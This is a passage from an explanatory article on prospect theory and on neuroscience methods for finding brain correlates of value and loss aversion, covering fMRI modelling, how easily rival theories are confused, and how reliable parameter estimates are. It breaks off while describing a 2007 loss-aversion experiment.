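# Whether neuroscience can explain human decisions: prospect theory, brain activity and the inside of machine learning systems

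## Prospect theory and the ways brain activity is measured

Prospect theory is a psychological theory of how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 as an alternative to expected utility theory, which most economists then used. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the theory and provided the numerical estimates that much later work starts from. Both versions are based on experiments in which people chose between gambles and sums of money. Since the mid-2000s, researchers in neuroeconomics, a field that combines economics, psychology and neuroscience, have looked for brain activity that corresponds to the theory's terms.

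Many people refuse a coin toss that pays $20 on heads and loses $15 on tails, although anyone who maximises expected value would accept it. Expected value is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, which here is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 15 = +$2.50. Prospect theory explains the refusal by loss aversion, written λ, which is how many times more heavily a loss counts than an equal gain. If λ is 2 and dollars otherwise count one for one, the toss is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 2 × 15 = −5, so the person refuses. Gain and loss balance when λ is 20/15, or about 1.33. On these assumptions, a person who refuses has a λ above 1.33 and one who accepts has a λ below it, and a long series of tosses with different stakes narrows the estimate.

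### Expected utility and the Allais choices

Economists already had an explanation for caution about gambles, called expected utility theory. It goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from axioms in the 1940s. In this theory, a person weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest sum. Each extra dollar usually adds less utility than the one before, so the dollars a person could lose matter slightly more than the dollars they could gain.

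That curve has very little effect when the stakes are small. If utility is the logarithm of total wealth, a common textbook assumption, a person refuses the $20/$15 toss only if their total wealth is less than $60. A steeper curve could explain why wealthier people refuse the toss, but it would also imply extreme caution about large gambles. Tversky and Kahneman argue more generally that people's reactions to losses and gains differ by far too much for income or wealth effects to explain.

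Expected utility theory allows the utility curve to take any shape, but it requires each outcome to count in exact proportion to its probability. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices to show that people do not treat probability this way.

| Choice | Option | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | – | 100% | – |
| First | B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
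| Second | C | – | 11% | 89% |
| Second | D | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people take A in the first choice and D in the second. If the utility of nothing is zero, preferring A to B means that u(100) is greater than 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100), which reduces to 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500). Preferring D to C means that 0.10·u(500) > 0.11·u(100). These two inequalities contradict each other for any utility curve. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of 100 million removed from each option, and under expected utility theory, removing something common to both options cannot change their ranking. The step from 99% to 100% seems to matter more to people than the step from 10% to 11%.

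Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in bets with no stated probabilities. They asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In one problem, 68% took a certain $25,000 over a bet that might pay $75,000 or nothing. When the experimenters removed the $25,000 that both options paid in the most common case, 77% took the riskier bet. 53% of the managers made both of these choices, which contradict each other.

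The Allais pattern is famous, but whether it appears depends on how the experiment is designed. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called it "a fragile empirical finding". It appears most often when the prizes are very large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when each option is presented as a simple list of probabilities. In some designs it reverses. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds, had the last two features, and 59% of 75 participants showed the pattern. Blavatskyy and colleagues contrast this with a laboratory experiment by Huck and Müller with small prizes, in which only 4 of 79 people (hypothetical money) and 6 of 74 (real money) violated expected utility theory in either direction.

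Its cause is also in dispute. Stecher and two co-authors (2020) attribute it to a dislike of ending up with nothing, and found weak evidence or none for the usual explanation, that people are drawn to certainty. Researchers also disagree about Allais's other example, the common ratio effect, in which people change their preference when the experimenter divides the winning probabilities of both options by the same number. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues argued that, because people's choices are partly random, the effect should be tested by having participants value each option separately. They found no systematic effect this way. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that the valuation test is biased, and that a stricter test on pairs of choices shows the effect to be "highly prevalent" in existing data.

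The violations are real, then, but they depend on the stakes and on how the problem is laid out. Participants in brain-scanning studies usually decide about small sums of real money, and the Allais pattern is weakest for small sums. An experimenter therefore has to check that the participants' own choices depart from expected utility theory before looking for the source of the departure in their brains.

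### The terms of prospect theory

Prospect theory divides a choice into two phases. In the framing phase, the chooser forms a picture of the options, including a reference point from which outcomes count as gains or losses. The reference point is often what the person has now. In the valuation phase, the chooser values each option as framed and picks the one with the highest value. The mathematics covers only valuation. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that no formal theory of framing exists, so in practice the researcher sets the reference point, usually at zero change in money.

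A value function v turns an amount of money x, counted from the reference point, into a value:

v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

Exponents below 1 bend the curve, so the difference between $10 and $20 counts for more than the difference between $110 and $120. The factor λ makes the curve steeper for losses, with a kink at zero.

A weighting function w turns a stated probability p into a decision weight:

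w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ equals 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is moderately below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to middling and large ones. Tversky and Kahneman explain both curves by diminishing sensitivity, the principle that a change has less effect the further it is from a natural boundary. For money, the boundary is the reference point. Probability has two boundaries, impossibility and certainty, so the weighting curve is steep at both ends and flat in the middle.

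The standard parameter values come from a study of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, each of whom took part in three one-hour sessions for a flat fee of $25. A computer displayed a gamble, for example a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The student then did the same with a second list of more closely spaced amounts. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the lowest sure amount the student accepted and the highest he or she rejected as the gamble's cash equivalent. They then fitted the two functions to each student's answers. The median estimates were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, and 0.61 for γ. For losses they fitted a separate weighting parameter, δ, with a median of 0.69.

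Suppose a gamble offers a 10% chance of winning $50. With γ at 0.61, the numerator of the weighting function is 0.10^0.61, or 0.245, and the denominator is (0.245 + 0.938)^(1/0.61), or 1.318. The weight is their ratio, about 0.19, which is nearly twice the actual probability. Multiplying the weight by v(50), which is 31.3, gives 5.8, the same value as a sure gain of about $7.40. The gamble's expected value is $5, and the students' median answer was $9. The formula therefore correctly predicts an answer above the expected value, but somewhat underestimates it.

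Overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones produces what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. The table gives the students' median cash equivalents for gambles on $100, with expected values in brackets.

| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Win $100 | $14 (5) | $78 (95) |
| Lose $100 | −$8 (−5) | −$84 (−95) |

People seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern. Flat payment does not seem to explain why the students overweighted small chances. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in Beijing, where students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. The average price for a 5% chance of a prize was still three times its expected value.

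These parameters are rough summaries. When students evaluated the same gamble in two sessions, their answers correlated at only 0.55 on average. The size of λ also depends on the rest of the model. The median student required a possible gain of $202 to accept a 50-50 gamble with a possible loss of $100. If value is proportional to dollars on each side and probabilities are taken at face value, that answer implies a λ of 2.02. With the curved value function and the weights given above, it implies a λ of about 1.7. The published 2.25 is the median of separate fits to each student, so it need not match either number. Comparing a person's λ with their brain activity therefore means comparing the activity with the output of a particular model.

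The weighting function also removes the contradiction in Allais's choices. At γ = 0.61, the last percentage point before certainty has a weight of 0.088, while the step from 10% to 11% has a weight of 0.009. The usual pair of answers, A and D, becomes possible whenever 500 million francs is worth between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much to the chooser as 100 million. Under expected utility theory, that ratio would have to be both above and below 1.10. But the standard exponent, an α of 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to prizes of up to $400, makes the larger sum 4.1 times as valuable, so a person with that value function would choose B. Explaining Allais's pattern therefore requires both the weights and a much flatter value curve at very large sums.

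The 1992 version of the theory differs from the 1979 version mainly in what it weights. The original applied the weighting function to each probability separately. Because the function overweights small probabilities, splitting a small chance in two increases its total weight. By the formula above, a 10% chance has a weight of 0.19, while two 5% chances have a weight of 0.13 each. A 5% chance of $100 plus a 5% chance of $99 would then beat a 10% chance of $100, which is plainly better. Kahneman and Tversky had avoided such results by assuming that people discard obviously inferior options before evaluating the rest. The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, ranks the outcomes first. The weight of a gain is w of the probability of doing at least that well, minus w of the probability of doing better. The $100 prize then gets a weight of 0.13 and the $99 prize about 0.05, so the worse gamble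 no longer wins. The later version also covers gambles with any number of outcomes and allows different weighting curves for gains and losses. For a toss with one gain and one loss, which is common in scanner experiments, the two versions agree as long as both curves are the same.

### How researchers record brain activity

Neurons communicate by action potentials, brief electrical pulses that a single cell can produce up to several hundred times a second. *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making* (Wu and Glimcher, 2018) distinguishes direct measurement of these pulses in single cells from indirect measurement with a scanner. Two other techniques fall between these. The resolutions below are typical and vary with the equipment.

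| Method | What it picks up | Detail in space | Detail in time | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity | 2–3 millimetres | Seconds | Healthy volunteers |
| MEG | Magnetic fields from many neurons active together | About a centimetre, worse for deep regions | Milliseconds | Healthy volunteers |
| Electrodes in patients | Voltage near the electrode, sometimes single cells | Millimetres or finer | Milliseconds | People awaiting surgery, mostly for epilepsy |
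| Single-neuron recording | Action potentials of individual cells | One cell | Milliseconds | Mainly monkeys and rodents |

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. When neurons in a region become more active, fresh blood flows in and changes the local level of oxygen, which the scanner can detect. This change peaks about five seconds after the neural activity. A person may weigh up a coin toss and answer within two seconds, so the signal mixes the reading of the amounts, the valuation and the decision, unless the experimenter separates them with long or irregular pauses. The scanner measures small cubes of tissue, each of which holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. Wu and Glimcher treat the signal from a cube as proportional to the average firing rate of its cells. Even if they are right, the signal may not change when half the neurons fire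 faster as a prize grows and the other half fire more slowly.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) avoids the delay. Sensors around the head measure the faint magnetic fields produced by electrical currents in the brain, millisecond by millisecond, so researchers can follow a decision as it forms. MEG's weakness is in locating the activity, because many different arrangements of currents inside the head would produce the same field outside it, and researchers need extra assumptions to choose among them. The problem is worst for structures deep in the brain, including the ventral striatum and the amygdala, which feature heavily in research on risky choice.

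Electrodes inside the brain show both when and where activity occurs. Surgeons implant them in some people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and some of these patients agree to play gambling games while in hospital. Doctors place the electrodes according to medical need. The samples are small, and the patients have a brain disorder and often take medication for it.

Researchers use animals to record systematically from single neurons. An experimenter can lower a fine electrode into a chosen region of a monkey's brain and count the pulses of one cell over hundreds of choices. The monkey works for juice instead of dollars, and it learns from long experience which picture stands for which amount or probability, whereas the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments read the probabilities off a display. Any comparison of the two kinds of data therefore has to account for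 differences in task as well as species.

### The regions that recur

A few brain structures appear often in this research. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) and the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) are overlapping regions low in the frontal lobe, behind the forehead and above the eyes. Activity there often rises with the value a person places on an option, whether it is food, a consumer good or money. The ventral striatum, deep in the brain, responds to rewards that a person expects or receives. Wu and Glimcher group all three with the midbrain cells that release dopamine, as parts of a network that assigns value. Researchers have long associated the amygdala, in the temporal lobe, with fear and learning about threats, so it was an obvious place to look for loss aversion.

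The ventral striatum receives a large supply of dopamine, a chemical messenger. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported recordings from dopamine neurons in animals learning to connect a signal with a reward. At first the cells fired in a burst when the reward arrived. After training, they fired at the signal and stayed at their usual rate when the expected reward followed. If the reward failed to come, their firing dropped below that rate. The cells seemed to register a prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, which a learner can use to correct its next prediction. The expected reward somewhat resembles a reference point, since the same drop of juice can produce a burst or no response, depending on what the animal expected. But prospect theory usually sets the reference point at what a person already has, which may be quite different from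 what the person expects.

Tversky and Kahneman used none of this biology to build their theory. They estimated λ, γ and the other parameters from people's choices on a computer screen, and their equations would describe those choices equally well even if no brain cell encoded these quantities. Many neuroeconomists take the more literal view, set out by Wu and Glimcher, that consistent choosers behave as they do because neurons encode the value of each option in their firing rates and the brain then selects the option with the highest rate. If that held for prospect theory, some measurable activity should fall about twice as steeply with a possible loss as it rises with an equal gain, and should respond to a 10% chance as though it were nearly 20%.

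## How a theory of choice is turned into a brain correlate

In model-based fMRI, researchers fit a theory to the choices a person makes in the scanner and use the fitted theory to calculate a number for every trial, usually the subjective value of the option on the screen. They then search the brain for places where the signal rises and falls with that number. A place that passes the statistical test is called a neural correlate of value. Because the number depends on the person's choices and the theory the researcher picked, a mistake in either carries over into the map of the brain.

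An imaginary experiment illustrates most of the steps. A participant is offered 256 coin tosses, one for each pairing of a gain (from $10 to $40 in steps of $2) with a loss (from $5 to $20 in steps of $1), and accepts or refuses each one. Brain-scanning studies of loss aversion often use a similar grid.

### From choices to a predicted signal

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the researcher needs a rule that turns values into probabilities of choosing. For a toss with gain G and loss L, a common rule is

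P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·G − c·L))

A computer finds the a, b and c that make the person's answers most probable. The ratio c/b is the estimate of λ. The constant a captures the person's general tendency to accept or refuse, whatever the amounts.

The leaning and λ are hard to tell apart. A person who has no loss aversion but dislikes gambling, and accepts a toss only if the gain exceeds the loss by more than $6, would give the same answer to 241 of the 256 tosses as someone with a λ of 1.5 and no such dislike. If the researcher leaves the leaning, a, out of the rule, the first person will appear to be loss-averse. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains and Losses Experienced*, report that estimates of the two quantities are so strongly correlated that neither is dependable. They also split a large set of risky choices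 at random, estimated λ from each half, and found no relation between people's ranks in the two halves. They call it "futile" to estimate λ from such data. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* recounts that Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers had earlier found a similar problem in cumulative prospect theory, where λ trades off against the curvature of the value function for losses because both describe how losses count.

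The researcher then calculates G − λL for each toss, leaving out the factor of one half that applies to every toss. A wrong λ changes all these values. Even when λ is right, the most attractive tosses have large gains, and people usually accept them quickly and confidently. A region that responds to gain size, speed or confidence will therefore also appear to respond to value.

The researcher then has to allow for the delay of the blood response. The computer marks each trial on a time line, with a height that depends on the trial's value, and replaces each mark with a standard curve that rises, peaks and dips before it settles. When trials are close together, the curves overlap and the computer adds them up. The result is the predicted signal for a region that tracks only value. But the true curve varies between people and between regions, and researchers disagree about how long the brain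 activity behind it lasts. *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* treats each offer as an instantaneous event. Other researchers model the activity as lasting until the participant answers, or for the whole trial. Longer activity produces a larger blood response, so if people take longer over some tosses than others, a difference in thinking time can be mistaken for a difference in value.

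Next comes the regression, which the computer repeats at every point of the brain:

signal = constant + β × predicted signal + other terms + noise

The other terms usually include head movement. The slope β measures how strongly the signal at that point changes with value. The researcher then tests whether the average slope across all participants differs from zero.

A scan contains tens of thousands of points. If 50,000 independent points held only noise, about 50 of them would still pass a threshold of p < 0.001. Most researchers therefore look for clusters. They keep the points that pass a first threshold and test whether chance would be likely to produce such a large group of neighbours. A significant cluster shows only that there is an effect somewhere inside it, so a very large one does little to locate a mental quantity. The result also depends on the first threshold, which published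 studies set anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.001. *Subjective value and decision entropy are jointly encoded by aligned gradients across the human brain* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Guest and Love, 2020) used the lenient end of that range and found one cluster of 515,033 cubic millimetres, about half a litre of tissue.

### Why a significant correlate rarely picks one theory

Suppose a region's activity follows G − 2L exactly, as it might in a person who counts losses double, but the researcher searches for G − L. Over the 256 tosses, the gains have a variance of 85 and the losses a variance of 21.25, and the two are uncorrelated because every gain appears with every loss. G − L and G − 2L therefore have variances of 106.25 and 170, and their covariance is 85 + 2 × 21.25 = 127.5. Their correlation is 127.5/√(106.25 × 170), or 0.95, so the researcher would find the region almost as easily with the wrong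 value of λ as with the right one.

Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, worked out the cost of such a mistake. If both regressors have the same variance, the estimated effect equals the true effect multiplied by ρ, the correlation between the regressors. The test statistic is

t = ρC√(T − 2) / √(1 + C²(1 − ρ²))

where T is the number of trials and C is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. In the two data sets that Wilson and Niv examined, C was 0.4 and 11. With C at 0.4 and 256 trials, the correct regressor in the example gives an expected t of about 6.4, and the wrong one about 6.0. Both are far above any usual threshold. In roughly one participant in seven, noise alone would make the wrong regressor fit better. A large group could separate the two if the brain followed one of them exactly, but there is no guarantee that it follows either.

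Wilson and Niv's test case was the learning rate, a parameter of models in which people learn from rewards. After each trial, the learner shifts the expected reward by a fraction α of the prediction error. A learner with α at 0 never changes the expectation, while one with α at 1 expects whatever reward came last. When the distribution of rewards stays the same throughout an experiment, the prediction errors for these two extremes still correlate at about 0.7.

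Wilson and Niv then reanalysed two published experiments, each with 16 participants, using every learning rate from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01. In the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, the learning rate barely changed the results. It mattered more in the vmPFC, in an experiment with drifting rewards and a much stronger signal. There the region's activity correlated significantly with prediction errors at low learning rates and with values at high ones, so a researcher could have drawn either conclusion about its function. Wilson and Niv conclude that researchers can tolerate a badly fitted parameter if they want to know where in the brain a signal is, but need a more careful design if they want to know what it represents. They tested only the learning rate, but the formula applies to any pair of regressors, including those built from the two values of λ above.

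One improvement is to enter gain and loss as separate regressors:

signal = constant + β_G·G + β_L·L + noise

Since gains and losses are uncorrelated in the grid, a regression can estimate their slopes separately. The ratio −β_L/β_G is a neural counterpart of λ, and should be near 2 in a region that follows G − 2L and near 1 in a region that follows G − L. Separate slopes also reveal regions that a single value regressor would mislabel. A region that responds only to gains would still correlate at 0.89 with G − L and at 0.71 with G − 2L. A region that responds to high stakes of either kind would have two positive slopes, whereas a measure of value should have a negative slope for losses. The ratio is unreliable when the slope for gains is close to zero, because a small error in that slope can make the estimate of λ enormous or negative.

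Even a well-measured λ does not show that the chooser follows prospect theory. Investors often describe risky assets by their mean and variance, and a person could likewise value a coin toss as its mean minus some multiple k of its variance. A toss with gain G and loss L has a mean of (G − L)/2 and a variance of ((G + L)/2)². For the $20/$15 toss these are 2.5 and about 306. A person who values tosses this way refuses it if k is above roughly 0.008, and a person who follows prospect theory refuses it if λ is above 1.33.

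In *Testing models at the neural level reveals how the brain computes subjective value*, Williams, Burke and colleagues (2021) fitted prospect theory and the mean-variance model to the choices from a well-known 2007 brain-scanning study of loss aversion, which the next section describes. Prospect theory predicted 85% of the choices correctly and the mean-variance model 86%, and their predictions matched on 88% of trials. Across participants, λ, the loss-aversion parameter, had a correlation of −0.77 with the weight on variance, so those who seemed more averse to losses also tended to seem more averse to variance. Brain activity that varies with one of these measures is therefore likely to vary with the other.

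### Three theories compared in the same brains

Williams and colleagues then tried to distinguish between the theories using brain data. They tested three theories against the scans to see which best explained the signal in each region, whereas researchers usually test only the theory that best fits the choices.

The researchers scanned 31 people and analysed 27, after leaving out three pilot participants and one whose scanner crashed. Each participant made 180 choices between two lotteries, shown as pie charts with two possible prizes each. The prizes ranged from 0 to 50 points, with each point worth 0.25 Swiss francs, and the probabilities ranged from 0 to 1. Participants had five seconds to choose and did not learn the outcomes in the scanner. Afterwards, they played the lotteries they had chosen in four randomly selected trials for real money, using a 20-sided die. They earned 30.63 francs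 on average, on top of a fixed 25 francs.

The lotteries came from earlier studies and covered a wide range of probabilities, variances and skews, so that the theories would disagree as often as possible. For a lottery that pays x₁ with probability p and x₂ otherwise, the three models were:

| Model | Value of the lottery |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | p·x₁^ρ + (1 − p)·x₂^ρ |
| Prospect theory | w(p)·x₁^ρ + (1 − w(p))·x₂^ρ |
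| Mean-variance-skewness | b₁·mean + b₂·variance + b₃·skewness |

Here ρ is the curvature of the value function, which the previous section called α. Skewness measures how lopsided a lottery is. Some people like positive skewness, which comes from a small chance of a large prize, for its own sake. The weighting function w had two parameters, one for its curvature and one for its height.

Despite the careful selection, the theories made the same predictions most of the time. Expected utility theory predicted 68% of the choices, prospect theory 74% and the mean-variance-skewness model 72%. Prospect theory and the mean-variance-skewness model made the same prediction on 87% of trials. When Williams and colleagues used each of the three models to rank all the lotteries by value, the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.89 to 0.98.

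The ordinary analysis of the scans could not distinguish between the models either. Whichever model supplied the values, activity in the striatum, the insula, the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (on the upper side of the frontal lobe) and part of the right parietal cortex rose with the summed value of the two lotteries. At the moment of choice, activity in the vmPFC rose with the difference between the two values. Williams and colleagues then calculated how well each model accounted for each participant's signal in these shared regions. They summarised the results as exceedance probabilities, which give the degree of confidence that a model is the best description for more people than any other model compared.

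| Region | Quantity | Best model | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striatum | Sum of the two values | Prospect theory | 1.00 |
| Right parietal cortex | Sum of the two values | Prospect theory | 0.98 |
| Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Sum of the two values | Mean-variance-skewness | 0.96 |
| Insula | Sum of the two values | No clear winner | – |
| vmPFC | Difference between the values | Mean-variance-skewness | 0.96 |

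Prospect theory explained the choices alone best, with an exceedance probability of 0.99. If Williams and colleagues had followed the usual procedure, they would have found correlates of prospect-theory value in all five regions and concluded that all five calculate it. They suggest instead that the brain represents value in more than one form, with the striatum and parietal cortex weighting outcomes by distorted probabilities and the frontal regions encoding summary statistics of the available options.

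This is the most direct attempt so far in this literature to use brain data to choose between theories of risky choice, and the method improves on testing one theory at a time. The conclusion about separate regions is much less secure. No lottery could lose money, so the experiment didn't test loss aversion, and "prospect theory" here means expected utility theory with a weighting function added. An exceedance probability near 1 means high confidence that one model leads the others, but the lead may be small. It also compares only the three models in the set, and Williams and colleagues point out that the data may have come from none of them. They compared the models separately in each region, and finding different winners in two regions is weaker evidence that the regions differ than a direct test would be. The vmPFC and striatal results also concern different quantities at different moments,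 which complicates the comparison. Because the study had 27 participants and the models agree so closely, the pattern needs replication in new people with new lotteries.

### Value and certainty in the same regions

The difference signal in the vmPFC might reflect how certain people were of their choice. Williams and colleagues used the size of the difference between the two lotteries' values, regardless of which lottery was better. A large difference makes the choice easy, and their participants answered faster in those cases.

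Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues examined this problem with scans of 104 people, which came from a project in which 70 teams analysed the same data. Participants accepted or refused coin tosses. For each person, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues fitted the rule for accepting given above and calculated two numbers for every toss. One was its value, the weighted sum of gain and loss. The other was the certainty of the decision, which they derived from the predicted probability p of accepting:

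certainty = p·log₂(p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

This is Shannon's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, with its sign reversed. It is lowest, at −1, when the person is equally likely to accept or refuse. It rises to −0.29 when the probability of accepting is 0.95 or 0.05, so certainty is high for both very good and very bad tosses. The measure seems to reflect how certain participants actually were. It was higher when they pressed "strongly accept" or "strongly reject" than when they pressed the weaker versions, although the model was fitted without that distinction. In a separate study of 28 people, it correlated at 0.45 with their own confidence ratings.

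In these data, value and certainty had an average correlation of only 0.16 across tosses, so one regression could estimate the effects of both. Activity in the vmPFC and the nucleus accumbens rose with both. Certainty had a significantly stronger effect than value in the vmPFC and in the amygdala on both sides, but the two effects did not differ significantly in the accumbens. No part of the brain showed a positive effect of value that was significantly larger than that of certainty. Across the medial frontal cortex, points that responded more to value also tended to respond more to certainty, with a correlation of 0.82. In areas higher up on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, activity fell as either quantity rose. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose that researchers stop calling regions such as the vmPFC "value areas", and suggest that the brain combines value and certainty into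 a general sense of how desirable a decision is.

The finding is a good reason to include certainty in any analysis that looks for value signals in the brain, but it does not establish that the vmPFC computes certainty. Easy decisions are also quick, and the regression did not control for response time, so the activity may reflect speed instead. A region that responded nonlinearly to value, with extra activity at both extremes, would also produce much the same result.

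The overlap can also distort comparisons between people. The gain exceeds the loss in 220 of the grid's 256 tosses, so most tosses are attractive to a person with a λ of 1, and certainty rises with value over most of the range. For a person with a λ of 2, the values spread evenly around zero, and certainty is equally high at both ends. A region that tracked only certainty would look like a value region in the first person but not in the second. A researcher who left certainty out of the analysis would find that this "value signal" weakens as λ increases.

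### Comparing one person with another

Many of the best-known claims about loss aversion in the brain are about differences between people, for example that the signal falls more steeply with losses in people who have a higher λ. To test such a claim, the researcher reduces each participant to one number for the brain and one for behaviour. Error in either number weakens the correlation between them:

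observed r = true r × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation between people that reflects lasting differences rather than noise. If the true correlation is 0.5, and reliability is 0.4 for the brain measure and 0.6 for λ, the observed correlation will be about 0.24. A researcher would need some 130 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, compared with 29 if both measures were perfectly reliable.

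The figure of 0.4 for the reliability of brain measurements is realistic. *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) pooled experiments that had scanned the same people more than once during the same task, and found an average reliability of 0.397. It also analysed 11 tasks from two newer projects, in which 45 and 20 people had returned for a second scan, and found values between 0.067 and 0.485. Reliability was lower in regions beneath the cortex, which include the striatum and the amygdala. Some studies report higher values. *The YOUth cohort study*, for example, gives averages between 0.44 and 0.64 for two tasks.

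Reliability can be low even when the scanner detects brain activity. Researchers designed many of these tasks to activate a region in nearly everyone, which makes the average response easy to find but leaves little variation between people to measure. None of these figures is for a neural λ, which is a ratio of two noisy slopes and is therefore likely to be less reliable than a simple measure of activation.

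For λ in behaviour, the estimates vary widely:

- Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 49 people twice, two weeks apart, with gambles that they had tailored to each person. The reliability of λ was 0.68, or 0.87 when they fitted both sessions in a single model. They cite earlier studies with correlations between about 0.25 and 0.61.
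- *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* gives a correlation of 0.95 over about a week, but in only 17 people.
- *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* puts the reliability of behavioural measures of risk-taking in general at 0.25, against 0.61 for people's own descriptions of their willingness to take risks.

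The higher figures are hard to reconcile with the random halves of Walasek and colleagues, where λ did not carry over from one half to the other at all. The results probably differ because Mkrtchian and colleagues gave people the same kind of tailored task twice, whereas Walasek and colleagues compared different sets of gambles. A person's λ can be stable on one task even if it mixes loss aversion with a dislike of gambling. If λ had a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.5 with a typical brain measure would shrink to about 0.16, and a researcher would need more than 300 people to detect it.

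Wilson and Niv's reassurance about badly fitted parameters does not apply to comparisons of this kind. Suppose everyone's brain activity follows G − λL with the same sensitivity to gains, but the researcher uses a λ of 2 for all participants, a common way to keep noisy individual estimates out of the analysis. In the 256-toss grid, the slope for "value" will be 0.75 in a person whose λ is 1 and 1.25 in a person whose λ is 3, so the researcher will conclude that loss-averse people have stronger value signals.

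In *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, Katahira and Toyama (2021) demonstrated the same problem with learning rates. They simulated 20 patients who learned slowly and 20 healthy people who learned twice as fast, and gave both groups identical brain responses to prediction errors. When they analysed everyone with one intermediate learning rate, the patients' responses appeared significantly weaker, by 0.68 standard deviations. When they entered received and expected reward as separate regressors, the false difference rose to 1.96 standard deviations in the slope for expected reward, because the error in the learning rate affects only that part. Adding trials increased the false difference further. Katahira and Toyama recommend checking whether a group difference remains when parameters are fitted to each person individually, though such estimates are noisy and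 can hide a real difference.

Even sound measures can give misleading correlations if a researcher searches the whole brain for the points that correlate best with λ and then reports the correlations at those points. In a study of 20 people, only correlations of at least about 0.68 pass a threshold of p < 0.001. If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, even a perfect true correlation would average only 0.49 when measured, so every significant result would be an overestimate.

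Vul, Harris, Winkielman and Pashler raised this objection in 2009 against studies of emotion and personality, some of which reported correlations above 0.8. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied that a properly corrected search is still a valid test of whether a correlation exists, and that Vul and colleagues had overstated the inflation. Yarkoni put more of the blame on small samples, in which only very large correlations can pass the threshold. These positions are compatible. The search can show that a relation exists, but researchers have to estimate its size from other data, such as new participants or a region they chose in advance. Elliott and colleagues found a clear case of such inflation in their own field. Reliabilities averaged 0.705 where researchers had published only those that passed a minimum value, and 0.397 where they had published all of them.

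Researchers still disagree about how many participants an imaging study of individual differences needs. In *Reproducible Brain-Wide Association Studies Require Thousands of Individuals* (2022), Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues used scans of about 50,000 people and found that most correlations between single brain measures and traits such as cognitive ability were far below 0.1. Spisak, Bingel and Wager answered that methods which combine many brain measures into one prediction can give repeatable results with much smaller samples. Others argued for collecting more data from each person, which raises reliability. In *Effect Sizes in Individual-Difference Research*, DeYoung, Hilger and colleagues take a middle position. They expect most of these studies to need at least hundreds of participants, even when the hypothesis concerns a single region. The exact number depends on the size of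 the effect.

All of these numbers are for differences between people. Testing whether the signal follows value from one trial to the next takes far fewer participants, because each person can provide hundreds of trials. The same 30 people may be enough to show that vmPFC activity rises with value on average, but far too few to show that the slope depends on each person's λ.

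## Loss aversion in the brain: the first finding and its retest

Researchers have proposed two explanations of why losses count for more than gains. The fear explanation is that a possible loss causes fear or anxiety, which turns people against the gamble. If so, activity in regions linked with negative emotion, such as the amygdala and the anterior insula (part of a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain), should rise as the possible loss grows. The single-system explanation is that the same regions respond to gains and losses, but their activity falls more for each dollar of possible loss than it rises for each dollar of possible gain. The vmPFC and the ventral striatum were the obvious candidates for these regions.

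### The 2007 experiment

In *The Neural Basis of Loss Aversion in Decision-Making Under Risk*, Tom, Fox and colleagues (2007) tested these explanations against each other. They scanned 16 people while they accepted or refused the 256 coin tosses in the grid described in the previous section, with gains from $10 to $40 and losses from $5 to $20. Each toss appeared for three seconds, followed by a pause of varying length. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "strongly accept" to "strongly reject", which the researchers hoped would keep them from following a fixed rule. The participants had received $30 a week earlier and knew that three of their decisions would count for real money.

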